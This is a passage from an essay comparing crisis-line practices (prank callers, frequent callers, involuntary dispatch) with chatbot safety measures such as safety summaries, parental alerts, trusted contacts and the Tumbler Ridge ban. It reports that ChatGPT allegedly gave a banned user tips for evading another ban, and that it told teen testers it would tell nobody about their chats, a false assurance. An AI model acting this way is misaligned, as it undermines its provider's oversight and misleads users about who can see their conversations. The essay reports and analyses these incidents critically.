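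These calls can be hard to interpret. A reporter for City Press' *Child Protection Week* spent eight hours at Childline Gauteng in South Africa, where an 11-year-old boy called almost ten times. In one call he shouted that he had been raped, then hung up when the counsellor offered to contact the police. In others he asked for ice cream or hurled insults while his friends giggled. The director, Lynn Cawood, said research shows that children phone up to 20 times before saying what happened to them, but she named no study.

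Udayavani reported that India's national children's line received 21.5 million calls between January 2018 and September 2020, 8.6 million of them silent. An official said some callers had stayed silent for 100 calls and spoken on the 101st.

These are anecdotes, and reliable figures are lacking on how many testing callers later seek help. Child Helpline International's *VCYP 2022 Global Data* (2023) groups silent, abusive and test calls with missed calls and requests for information, so it cannot show who came back. *Outcomes and effectiveness of children's helplines* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Donovan, 2019) explains that callers are difficult to follow because contact is often brief and anonymous. None of the evaluations it reviewed tracked callers over time against a control group.

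Some prank calls are only pranks. Weatherall, Danby and colleagues analysed prank calls to children's helplines, including some the callers had posted on YouTube. The callers used their knowledge of how counselling conversations normally go to set traps involving taboo language. They seem to have wanted an audience, like some of the people who share jailbreaks online.

Still, it makes sense to treat a prank as a possible first step toward asking for help, even if only a few of the callers are in trouble. A patient reply takes a few minutes, whereas a scolding might stop an abused child from ever calling again. The main drawback is that these calls take up time other callers need. Childline Gauteng answered only 70% to 80% of its calls, and its counsellors tell children who keep testing that someone else may be struggling to get through.

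### People who call again and again

Matthew Spittal and colleagues studied calls made between December 2011 and May 2013 to Lifeline, Australia's largest telephone helpline. Pirkis, Middleton and colleagues (2016) report the results in *Frequent callers to telephone helplines*, alongside a literature review and three other studies. Spittal's team defined frequent callers as people who averaged at least two calls every three days over any period longer than a week. These 2,594 people were about 3% of callers but made 60% of the calls, averaging about 95 each, compared with fewer than two for everyone else. The figures are approximate because the researchers assumed that each phone number belonged to one person and had to leave out blocked numbers.

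The pattern is less extreme in the United States, at least under a stricter definition of a frequent caller. *How to Help Frequent Callers to Suicide Prevention Helplines* (Mishara, 2024) reports that 185 people each called the national lifeline 30 or more times in October 2020. They were 0.2% of callers and made 7% of the calls, averaging about two calls a day each.

Frequent callers to Lifeline Australia were more likely than other callers to have problems with suicidality, self-harm, mental illness or domestic violence. Older studies had mostly found no link between suicidality and how often people called, but many of them counted anyone who had called twice as a frequent caller. This puts people who call back once in the same group as people who call every day, a problem Mishara also criticises in research. The Australian result is more convincing because it separates the two groups.

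In a survey at two Lifeline centres, 69 people said they had called at least 20 times in the past month. Of these, 86% regularly called to tell Lifeline how they were feeling, 59% had nobody else to talk to, and 39% said they were in an immediate crisis. So a call can be part of a routine and still be urgent. In longer interviews with 19 of them, some described a habit they couldn't resist, some wanted support with constant stress, and some called when something upset them. Anonymity and unlimited access helped keep them calling.

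#### Limiting calls or assigning one worker

Pirkis and colleagues reviewed the literature and found only three studies that had tested a way of helping frequent callers. Limiting the number and length of calls, or assigning one worker to the caller, showed promise in reducing calls and, to a lesser extent, suicidality. This evidence is weak because the three studies date from 1980 to 1995, and the research in the review often used small or unrepresentative samples. A drop in calls is also hard to interpret, since a person may call less because they feel better or because they have given up on the service.

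Pirkis and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches. A frequent caller who agreed would give up anonymity and speak to the same specially trained worker at set times, perhaps daily at first and then less often. In an acute crisis, they could still call the ordinary line. The researchers recommended testing the model in a randomised trial, partly because people might use both services and end up calling more. Ten years later, LifeLine International's *Frequent Caller Management* (2026), a guide for crisis lines worldwide, still calls the model "proposed".

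The guide says that services should never regard frequent callers as time-wasters, and that denying them service as a punishment could be harmful. It recommends telling them openly about their pattern of calls and checking for suicide risk on every call. It warns that leaving frequent calling unmanaged can harm the caller and make access less fair for everyone else.

Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers answer calls in the UK and Ireland, sets limits on callers. According to Samaritans' *I have been restricted from calling*, the limits apply to anyone who spends 20 hours talking to volunteers or makes 100 calls within 30 days. The caller hears a recorded message asking for their name and number. A member of staff then calls back to discuss why they need the service so much, where else they could get help, and whether a support plan would let them keep talking to volunteers.

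The restriction lasts 30 days if the caller and staff never speak, or if they speak and staff decide to keep it. The policy is weak in the first case, because a caller too anxious to leave a voicemail gets the same restriction as someone who refuses to cooperate. The Morning Star has also criticised Samaritans for making the policy hard to find, since callers can't respect a limit they don't know exists. But Samaritans does publish its thresholds, while OpenAI doesn't publish thresholds for bans.

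### Abusive and sexual calls

LifeLine International tells services to have a separate policy for abusive callers because these callers have different motives and needs. Such a policy is hard to apply in practice because a person in crisis may also shout and swear.

The 988 Lifeline, the American suicide and crisis service, is a network of more than 200 local centres reachable by phone, text or chat. Its *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* (2020, updated in 2024) tells counsellors to let angry people explain themselves and not to order them to calm down. Even when a conversation seems abusive, the counsellor should ask directly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm that day and thoughts of harming others. The counsellor should then explain what the service can offer, warn that abuse will end the conversation, and end it if the abuse continues.

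If this happens repeatedly, a supervisor may call the person back to explain what the centre plans to do. The centre can also divert the caller to a recording that tells them to call 911 in an emergency, but only after staff have assessed the caller as not at risk and tried the alternatives with the national 988 team. Severe harassment may justify involving the police. Centres are not allowed to block or ban anyone, although always sending a caller to a recording may have much the same effect.

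| Service and behaviour | When it sets a limit | What it does | How the caller can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans, frequent calls | 20 hours or 100 calls in 30 days | Asks the caller to speak to its support team | Agree a support plan, or wait out a 30-day restriction |
| Samaritans, abusive calls | Volunteers repeatedly report threats, sexual abuse or personal attacks | Stops taking calls from the number for 90 days, then for 12 months if the abuse resumes | Wait until the restriction ends |
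| 988 Lifeline, abusive contacts | Counsellors and supervisors judge each case | Warns, ends the conversation, and may divert repeat callers to a recording | Contact the service again, since bans are not allowed |

Samaritans has become much stricter about callers seeking sexual gratification. According to Samaritans' *Feedback on historic service*, volunteers now end such calls promptly. The charity also says that its former "Brenda Line", which it closed in 1987, should never have existed.

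988 treats pranks more gently than abuse. A counsellor ends an obvious prank firmly but invites the person to contact the service if they ever need it, because they may later be in crisis. If the prank is less obvious, the counsellor points out inconsistencies in the story and asks what really prompted the call.

The setting closest to a chatbot is an American sexual assault hotline that works by web chat. *Pranks, Obscene Chatters, and Ambiguous Content* (Nason, Moylan and colleagues, 2024) examines how its staff handled suspicious conversations. Staff gently redirected ambiguous conversations and set firm limits on clear abuse. Some people then left, while others tried to draw the staff back in, as some users do when a chatbot refuses.

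### Acting without the caller's consent

988 counsellors sometimes send the police or an ambulance to a person who has refused help. The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) and its supplemental guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, set out the steps:

1. The counsellor asks everyone about suicidal thoughts in the past few days and about any self-harm that day. In a text conversation, this should happen within about five to seven messages.
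2. If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability to act, and "buffers", the things that protect them.
3. Risk is imminent if the person is likely to kill or seriously harm themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. The counsellor must then work with them on the least invasive measure that could keep them safe, such as a safety plan or a visit from a mobile mental health team.
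4. The counsellor sends emergency services without consent only as a last resort, if the person can't or won't take steps to stay safe or has already begun an attempt.
5. A supervisor reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and considers whether something less invasive would have worked.

The number of previous calls does not appear among these criteria.

#### How often it happens

Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed figures for Vibrant Emotional Health, the organisation that runs 988. Centres that reported data for October 2019 to September 2023 sent emergency services in 2.0% of calls, or 38,759 out of nearly two million. At least 16,402 of these dispatches were involuntary, about one for every 120 calls. In several thousand more, responders couldn't find the person, and the data don't show whether that person had agreed to the dispatch.

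The averages don't show how much centres differed. In 2007, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across four centres. Some centres may have received more urgent calls, but the chance of a dispatch probably also depended on which centre answered. Drapeau warns that centres record cases differently and that many stopped reporting.

When a relative or another person called about someone at imminent risk, involuntary dispatches were more common than voluntary ones (28% versus 16% of such calls in 2021 data). When people at imminent risk called about themselves, both shares were about 26%. A likely reason for the difference is that it's harder to get someone's agreement without speaking to them.

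#### Benefit and harm

The strongest argument for allowing involuntary dispatch is what happened when crisis lines had no clear rules. Researchers who monitored American crisis lines in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 calls in which a suicide attempt was under way. Counsellors sent emergency services in six. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor did not start a rescue. According to Drapeau, these findings led to the first guidelines for callers at imminent risk.

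Talking often seems to be enough, though. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould and colleagues, 2016) examined 491 calls from 2012 that counsellors considered to involve imminent risk. In 192 calls (39%), the counsellor judged that the risk had fallen enough during the call to make a rescue unnecessary. Counsellors sent help without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter of the 491 calls. These figures rest on the counsellors' own judgement, and it would be unethical to withhold ambulances at random to measure how many lives they save.

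Critics argue that non-consensual interventions drive people away. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), from a crisis line for transgender people, calls for an end to all of them. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that 988's December 2022 policy had dropped the term "active rescue" but worked much as before. Some also doubt that anyone can identify imminent risk. Drapeau quotes Simon's 2006 argument that the word "imminent" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists", since suicide risk can change from minute to minute.

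According to Drapeau, an April 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults found that 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. CBS News, citing the same survey, put each fear at about one in five. Both sources' figures are far higher than the actual rate of dispatch, but the poll didn't measure whether anyone had decided against calling.

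Even if fear of the police kept away only one potential caller in 100, it would affect about as many people as involuntary dispatch does, although most of those kept away would be in less danger. Publishing accurate figures might reduce the fear, and sending mental health teams instead of police might reduce it further.

### What a chatbot provider could borrow

The most useful practice to copy is asking a direct question before imposing a penalty. The user's answer provides information that a second automated flag may not. A novelist can explain the book, and a person in distress may say so. If the flag was wrong, the user loses a few seconds answering the question instead of possibly losing their account to a ban.

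A chatbot can ask this question itself, as a 988 counsellor would, but a reviewer handling account enforcement usually has only the transcript and can't ask what the user meant. In less urgent cases, a staff member could contact the user before deciding on a longer restriction, as Samaritans' system suggests.

People are less likely to answer honestly if they fear the consequences. Someone planning an attack has a strong reason to lie. A suicidal user who believes that a "yes" will bring the police may also lie, or stop mentioning suicide. A provider should therefore explain what it will do with an answer, and keep talking with the person if they admit to being in danger.

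Under the 988 steps, the suicide attempts that Adam Raine reportedly disclosed would also have mattered more than how many times he was flagged. A 988 counsellor must check whether an attempt is in progress when someone admits to harming themselves that day, even if the person has never called before.

Crisis lines' practice of asking everyone about suicide wouldn't transfer to chatbots. People contact 988 because it is a crisis service, and centres classed about 3% of calls as imminent risk. OpenAI estimated suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that risk is much rarer among chatbot users, most of whom came for help with something else. A chatbot would need some sign of distress before asking, so it would still miss people whose messages show none.

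The reasons for limiting callers don't transfer well to chatbots either. Crisis lines limit calls because one caller can occupy a counsellor whom another needs, and they restrict abuse to protect volunteers. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, and it is uncertain whether abuse can harm it. The stronger reason for limits is that unlimited access can reinforce dependence. This risk may be greater with a chatbot because it is always available without a queue. Gradually reducing a user's access with their agreement seems better suited to this risk than suddenly suspending access, but the gradual approach is untested even on telephone lines.

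Patience can also be more dangerous from a chatbot than from a counsellor. A user who keeps asking a model for weapon instructions might eventually get them if its safeguards weaken, whereas a child who prank-calls a helpline 20 times won't. The model can be as patient as Childline about insults and strange stories, but it has to refuse the dangerous request every time.

988's rule that a supervisor reviews every dispatch would also be practical for AI companies' referrals to the police. OpenAI made just over 200 such referrals in a quarter, so a second person could examine each one and ask whether something less invasive would have worked.

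## Remembering warning signs and alerting family or friends

A provider that notices warning signs can respond without calling the police or closing an account. It can make the chatbot more careful in the user's later conversations, as OpenAI's safety summaries do, or it can alert someone close to the user. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026, along with a "trusted contact" feature that lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to alert. It had offered alerts to parents since September 2025. Unlike a safety summary, which stays inside the company, an alert goes to a relative or friend, who may be the best person to help or may be contributing to the problem.

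### Safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how safety summaries carry warning signs from one conversation to the next:

1. A conversation contains signs of possible suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when such signs justify a note, but the company hasn't published the criteria.
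2. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about what happened.
3. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, which it doesn't specify, and doesn't use it for general personalisation.
4. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern and the note is relevant, ChatGPT takes it into account. It may try to calm the situation, refuse dangerous details or suggest something safer.

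A note can be much more informative than a count of flags because it can record that a user described a suicide attempt as their own, as Adam Raine reportedly did.

An error in a note carries over into later conversations. If the model mistook a novelist's character for the novelist, ChatGPT might become cautious about the next chapter too, and the novelist wouldn't know why. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct a note.

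### What the test results leave out

OpenAI tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult simulated conversations. It published the improvement in each test but not the rate before or after. It also didn't say whether a 50% improvement means a relative increase, such as from 60% to 90%, or an increase of 50 percentage points. Since no rate can exceed 100%, each figure still sets an upper limit on the starting rate.

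| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible starting rate, if relative | Highest possible starting rate, if in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chat, suicide or self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| One long chat, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several chats, suicide or self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several chats, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

Before the update, then, ChatGPT failed in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide or self-harm. It may still fail in many of them, since a rise in its success rate from 20% to 30% would also be a 50% improvement. OpenAI chose hard cases, so failures in everyday use should be less common.

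The results for single chats are also weak evidence about the notes, which are meant to carry information between chats. OpenAI had separately trained ChatGPT to pay more attention to earlier parts of the same conversation. Only the 39% and 52% figures, from tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, could reflect the notes.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI doesn't say who or what gave the scores. If the scale starts at 1, the accuracy average could mean that most notes had a small inaccuracy, or that about one in six was entirely wrong and the rest were perfect.

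The company gives no false positive rate for writing notes about people who aren't in danger or for refusing harmless requests because of a note. It tested everyday chats and found that users didn't meaningfully prefer answers with or without the notes. This is reassuring for most people, but everyday chats reveal little about how the notes would affect a horror writer.

### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT can alert a parent only after the parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but the other has to accept it. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* suggested before the launch that persuading teenagers to link their accounts could be difficult.

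According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, automated systems first look for messages that suggest a serious risk of self-harm. A small team of trained reviewers then checks for signs of acute distress. If the reviewers find any, the parent gets a text message, email or push notification. The alert explains in general terms what OpenAI detected and links to sources of support. Parents can't read the conversation. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent.

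OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms. In *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its launch announcement for parental controls, it says "it's better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent. In July 2026 it extended the alerts to cases where it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It says these alerts aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. But a parent who is alerted only after a ban may learn about the violence rather late.

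Instagram, which Meta owns, already blocked searches for suicide and self-harm terms and showed links to helplines instead. Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) announced that Instagram would also alert parents who supervise a teenager's account if the teenager repeatedly tried such searches within a short time. The threshold is "a few searches", but Meta doesn't give the exact number. Meta set it low enough to cause some false alarms, while acknowledging that too many would make parents take the alerts less seriously. The feature became available worldwide in August 2026.

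Meta dropped the requirement of repetition for conversations with its chatbot. Its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says that one clear reference to self-harm can be enough, even if it is subtle. A person reviews every flagged chat, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The difference makes sense because a conversation often reveals much more about someone's reasons than a one-word search does.

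### A disputed test of ChatGPT's alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's parental alerts in 2026 for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, in conversations lasting up to an hour, but no alert arrived. They received alerts only on accounts that already had weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

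Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource. Parents received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating. Neither led to a follow-up alert as the sensitive conversations continued. Two out of 450 isn't a detection rate, because one alert can cover many prompts and the threshold for messaging a parent should be higher than for showing a helpline link. Still, it is hard to see why a working system would send so few alerts.

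OpenAI objected that the testers hadn't waited for the accounts to finish linking, which can take several hours while it checks the parent's identity. It says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are active. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alerts, but "several hours" could be longer than three. OpenAI could settle the dispute by publishing when each test account became active.

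The institute concludes that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says. If so, OpenAI requires teenagers to persist before they get help, which the 988 crisis line does not. But accounts with weeks of history had presumably also had time to finish linking, so a linking delay, which is OpenAI's explanation, would produce the same pattern. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts one night because something seems wrong may get no alert until the next day.

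Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media also said that ChatGPT told testers it wouldn't tell anybody about their conversations. That assurance is false on an account linked to a parent's, where a reviewer may read the chat and the parent may hear about it.

The institute also found weaknesses in the help offered inside the chat. According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), ChatGPT failed to refer the teenager to a crisis service in more than one in four cases where testers thought it should have. OpenAI replied that its own data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18. Both could be true, because a rising total doesn't show whether the teenagers who needed the information saw it.

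### Trusted contacts for adults

OpenAI launched the adult version, Trusted Contact, on 7 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user chooses one adult, who has a week to accept, and either person can later withdraw.

If automated systems detect a possible serious risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact. It encourages the user to contact that person directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then read the chat, ideally in under an hour, and decide whether to send the alert. At launch the trigger was talk of self-harm, but OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* now mentions only suicide.

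The sample message on that page says the user "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". It asks the contact to reach out, adds that the system may have misunderstood, and says the contact isn't responsible for keeping the person safe. It includes no details or transcripts of the chat.

Telling the user first is more honest than alerting a friend in secret, and it may prompt the user to reach the friend before ChatGPT does. It also gives the user time to remove the friend as a contact. OpenAI doesn't say whether this would stop an alert that reviewers are already considering.

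The help page on parental alerts doesn't describe any such advance message for teenagers. A 17-year-old may therefore learn about an alert from a parent, while an 18-year-old gets a warning and a chance to speak first.

#### How many people use it

OpenAI told NPR in September 2026 that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) suggests that many people don't know about it. The reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen it mentioned, and a colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it. When the reporter asked about the feature, the voice version of ChatGPT at first replied that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work with voice.

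Low uptake would severely limit the benefit. If one user in 20 had a trusted contact, and people in crisis were as likely to have one as anyone else, ChatGPT would have nobody to alert for 19 out of 20 people in crisis. People in crisis may be less likely than others to sign up. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others.

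OpenAI could raise uptake by offering the feature to every new user. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, also thinks it would be best to offer it to everyone before an emergency.

OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts of either kind it has sent, how many were false alarms, or whether the people concerned got help. Its planned Community Safety Report could include these figures, but Rijo notes that the company hasn't listed the metrics the report will cover.

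### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans had tried something similar on Twitter in 2014. Its free app, Samaritans Radar, let people monitor the tweets of accounts they followed. If a tweet contained a word or phrase from a list of possible signs of distress, the app emailed the follower a link to it, with advice on how to offer support. The charity wanted to help friends see worrying tweets they might have missed.

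Samaritans launched Radar on 29 October and suspended it on 7 November. The charity apologised the following week, closed the app permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

Looking back, Samaritans gives several reasons. The app never notified the people it monitored or asked for their consent. Users with mental health problems feared that people would censor their own tweets, making Twitter less useful for finding support. Bullies could also have signed up to learn when someone was vulnerable. Privacy International's *Samaritans test online app to identify those in need of help* adds that critics complained about a high error rate and about having to make their tweets private or join a list of exempt accounts to opt out.

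| System | Who agrees to it | What triggers a message | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | Only the follower | A listed word or phrase in a tweet | The tweet itself |
| Instagram search alerts | Families who use parental supervision | Several searches for suicide or self-harm terms in a short time | That the teenager repeatedly searched for such terms |
| ChatGPT parental alerts | Parent and teenager | Signs of serious self-harm risk, confirmed by reviewers | The general reason |
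| ChatGPT trusted contact | User and contact | Talk of suicide, judged serious by reviewers | The general reason |

OpenAI's design avoids Radar's worst mistakes, since strangers can't sign themselves up for alerts and a person reviews each case. But people tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, so an unexpected alert could feel like a much greater betrayal than one from Radar, which scanned public tweets.

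Radar closed before anyone could measure whether it helped or harmed people. The objections were predictions, though some came from the people it was supposed to protect. The BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reported that some critics said the app made people with mental health problems feel more vulnerable.

### Early support, privacy and silence

The case for telling someone rests largely on research showing that social connection protects against suicide. That research supports having a friend who calls, but it doesn't show that an automated message will prompt a friend to call, or that the call will go well. Some evidence suggests that people want the option. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that focus group participants who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt wanted to be able to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

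The people in Whiteside's groups already attended peer support, so they had probably found it helpful to open up to others. Someone who has never confided in anyone may react very differently.

Alerting the wrong person is most dangerous for teenagers. OpenAI's identity checks should prevent a stranger from posing as a parent, but they can't detect whether a parent is violent or is causing the teenager's distress. Withholding the transcript offers limited protection, because an angry parent can demand to see the phone. Unlinking the accounts also alerts the parent. Nobody has published figures on how often such alerts make a home less safe.

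Adults face less of this risk because they choose the contact, but a partner who seemed trustworthy at the time may be the problem months later. A controlling partner could also insist on being chosen. Occasional reminders to review the choice, shown only to the user, would help more with the first problem than the second.

Alerts may also lead people to stop confiding in the chatbot, though no study has measured this effect on ChatGPT users. The closest evidence is the poll in which many Americans feared that using 988 would bring the police. Most people find a message to their mother less frightening than a police visit, but a teenager may fear the message more. People who stop confiding could lose both the alert and the chatbot's encouragement to seek help, or they could move to a service with fewer safeguards.

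Safety summaries involve much less of this risk because nobody outside the company learns anything. They also do less, since they only make the chatbot more careful, while an alert can lead a friend or relative to stay with the user overnight. It seems reasonable to use summaries widely if OpenAI publishes their error rates and lets users correct mistakes in them, and to reserve alerts for serious cases that a person has reviewed.

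Trusted contacts are more clearly based on the user's consent than parental alerts are. OpenAI could offer teenagers something closer to trusted contacts by letting them name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, for cases where the danger is at home. Reviewers would then have someone else to contact when a chat suggests that a parent is hurting the child. Without such an option, they must either alert that parent or alert nobody in the family.

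## Tumbler Ridge: an account ban without a call to the police

OpenAI's most criticised decision about referrals was not to tell the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, Canada. In June 2025 the company closed her ChatGPT account after flagging her conversations about gun violence. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

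### From the flag to the lawsuits

OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026. According to the letter, signed by the company's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her for breaking the rules but did not tell the police because it had not seen "credible and imminent planning".

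Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it did not detect her. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public and passed it to the police.

Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says Van Rootselaar used the new account to continue planning. On the day of the attack, the 18-year-old shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school.

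Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team after the attack. In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

By then the family of a girl who survived with serious injuries was already suing. More than 30 relatives of victims and other people affected by the attack have since filed lawsuits in California. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province wants damages to help pay for a new school, mental health care and other costs. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, and says that Altman promised reforms but didn't follow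 through.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. That argument is about where to hold the trial, but it also suggests a defence on the merits, that other institutions had their own chances to prevent the attack. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that the decision not to report Van Rootselaar was made in the United States. No court has yet tested the allegations.

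### Who decided not to call

The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. It cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal after the shooting. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes a more specific allegation by other plaintiffs, who blame the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies those claims. O'Leary's letter presents the decision as the result of a review and mentions no disagreement.

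The chats would show how alarming the case looked in June 2025. According to Weichel, the province asked OpenAI for them and the company refused. Internal messages would show who recommended what, and the lawsuits may eventually force OpenAI to produce both.

If the whistleblowers are right, the written threshold was only part of the problem, because the people who had read the conversations wanted to call the police. A lower threshold would not have helped if executives could still overrule them. A company could reduce this risk by requiring anyone who rejects a reviewer's recommendation to record the reason. Supervisors at the 988 crisis line review every dispatch of emergency services, but the Tumbler Ridge case is a reason to also review some decisions not to act.

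British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The public evidence doesn't support a stronger claim than "could". Almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack. After a call, officers might have spoken to Van Rootselaar, found weapons or connected the report with something they already knew, or they might have found no grounds to act. A referral would have given them the chance to find out.

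### The old threshold and the new one

In deciding whether to call the police, OpenAI looked for credible and imminent *planning* in June 2025, but its newer criteria require only a credible and imminent *risk*. A user can meet them without ever discussing the target, means or timing of an attack. According to OpenAI's safety statement of April 2026, it investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply using "structured criteria", and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company doesn't publish those criteria.

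The change matters most for people who reveal only part of what they intend. Someone who writes for weeks about wanting to kill classmates, but never names a day or a weapon, might not meet a test based on planning but could meet one based on risk. Users who have already been refused also have a reason to leave out the details reviewers look for, so a strict test may miss the more careful ones.

The newer test also depends more on the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer can find a target, a weapon and a date in a transcript, but assessing risk requires a prediction about someone they have never met. More people who are only angry, obsessed or writing fiction could meet this test.

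O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. That is an important admission but weak evidence that the new criteria work, because everyone at the company now knows what happened. A better test would be to mix this file with several hundred other old ones and give them to reviewers who don't know the case. The criteria would look useful if the reviewers referred this file and only a few others, but catching it would mean little if they referred half of the files.

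The statement also leaves the meaning of "imminent" unclear. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so either the risk looked more immediate in June than it turned out to be, or OpenAI now uses the word loosely. Crisis lines also have difficulty defining "imminent" when they assess suicide risk. A provider could instead ask how serious the danger is and whether anyone else could notice it.

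Imminence is an even worse test for someone trying to develop a biological weapon, who might work for months before anyone was in immediate danger. OpenAI can ban such a user because its rules cover weapons development. But its published standard for notifying the police is an imminent and credible risk, and the user may not appear to pose one until it is too late.

According to the letter, OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", which means before the attack. If the more flexible criteria were in force by early February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence. The letter doesn't mention any such review. Rechecking old cases after lowering a threshold would be a fairly easy precaution, since reviewers would already have identified the accounts.

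### What the second account shows about bans

Banning a user from a chatbot also stops the provider from seeing what that user asks. Before OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar in June 2025, it could see what she was asking and whether her requests were getting worse. After the ban, it could see nothing from her until she came back, and it didn't recognise her when she did.

She must also have realized from the ban that the company had noticed her conversations. A banned person may return and write more cautiously, or switch to a chatbot from a company that has no record of them. A ban without a referral to the police can thus make a dangerous person harder to detect, while nobody outside the company knows there was a concern.

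MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) cites a Mother Jones investigation that found ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar tips on avoiding another ban. If this is true, OpenAI's model helped a user evade OpenAI's own enforcement. The model may have had no access to the first account's history, but a user who asks how to avoid another ban reveals that they have already been banned. A provider could train its models to treat that question as a warning sign, or at least to decline to answer it.

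Returning after a ban for violence is a form of persistence, and it is better evidence than rewording a refused question, because the user has already been through a human review and has taken some trouble to come back. Returning after a ban for other reasons means much less. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and many of those users must have signed up again. In the letter, O'Leary promises better detection of repeat violators, with priority for the highest-risk offenders. That priority is sensible because no company can investigate every spammer who opens a new account.

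OpenAI could also have left the first account open, refused anything related to violence, and had someone read the conversations regularly. That would have let the company keep seeing what the user wrote, but it would have been secretly watching a person it thought might be dangerous without telling anyone who could intervene. If reviewers are worried enough to want to keep watching, they probably have a case for a referral. A ban alone is easier to defend when reviewers have concluded that nobody is in danger.

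Some safeguards work even if the provider doesn't recognise a returning user. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including the equipment used and how the attackers obtained it. Bot Mutiny notes that these limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Opening a second account therefore doesn't get around them. Historians, journalists and teachers will also get worse answers, although they can find much of the same information elsewhere.

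### More than 200 referrals

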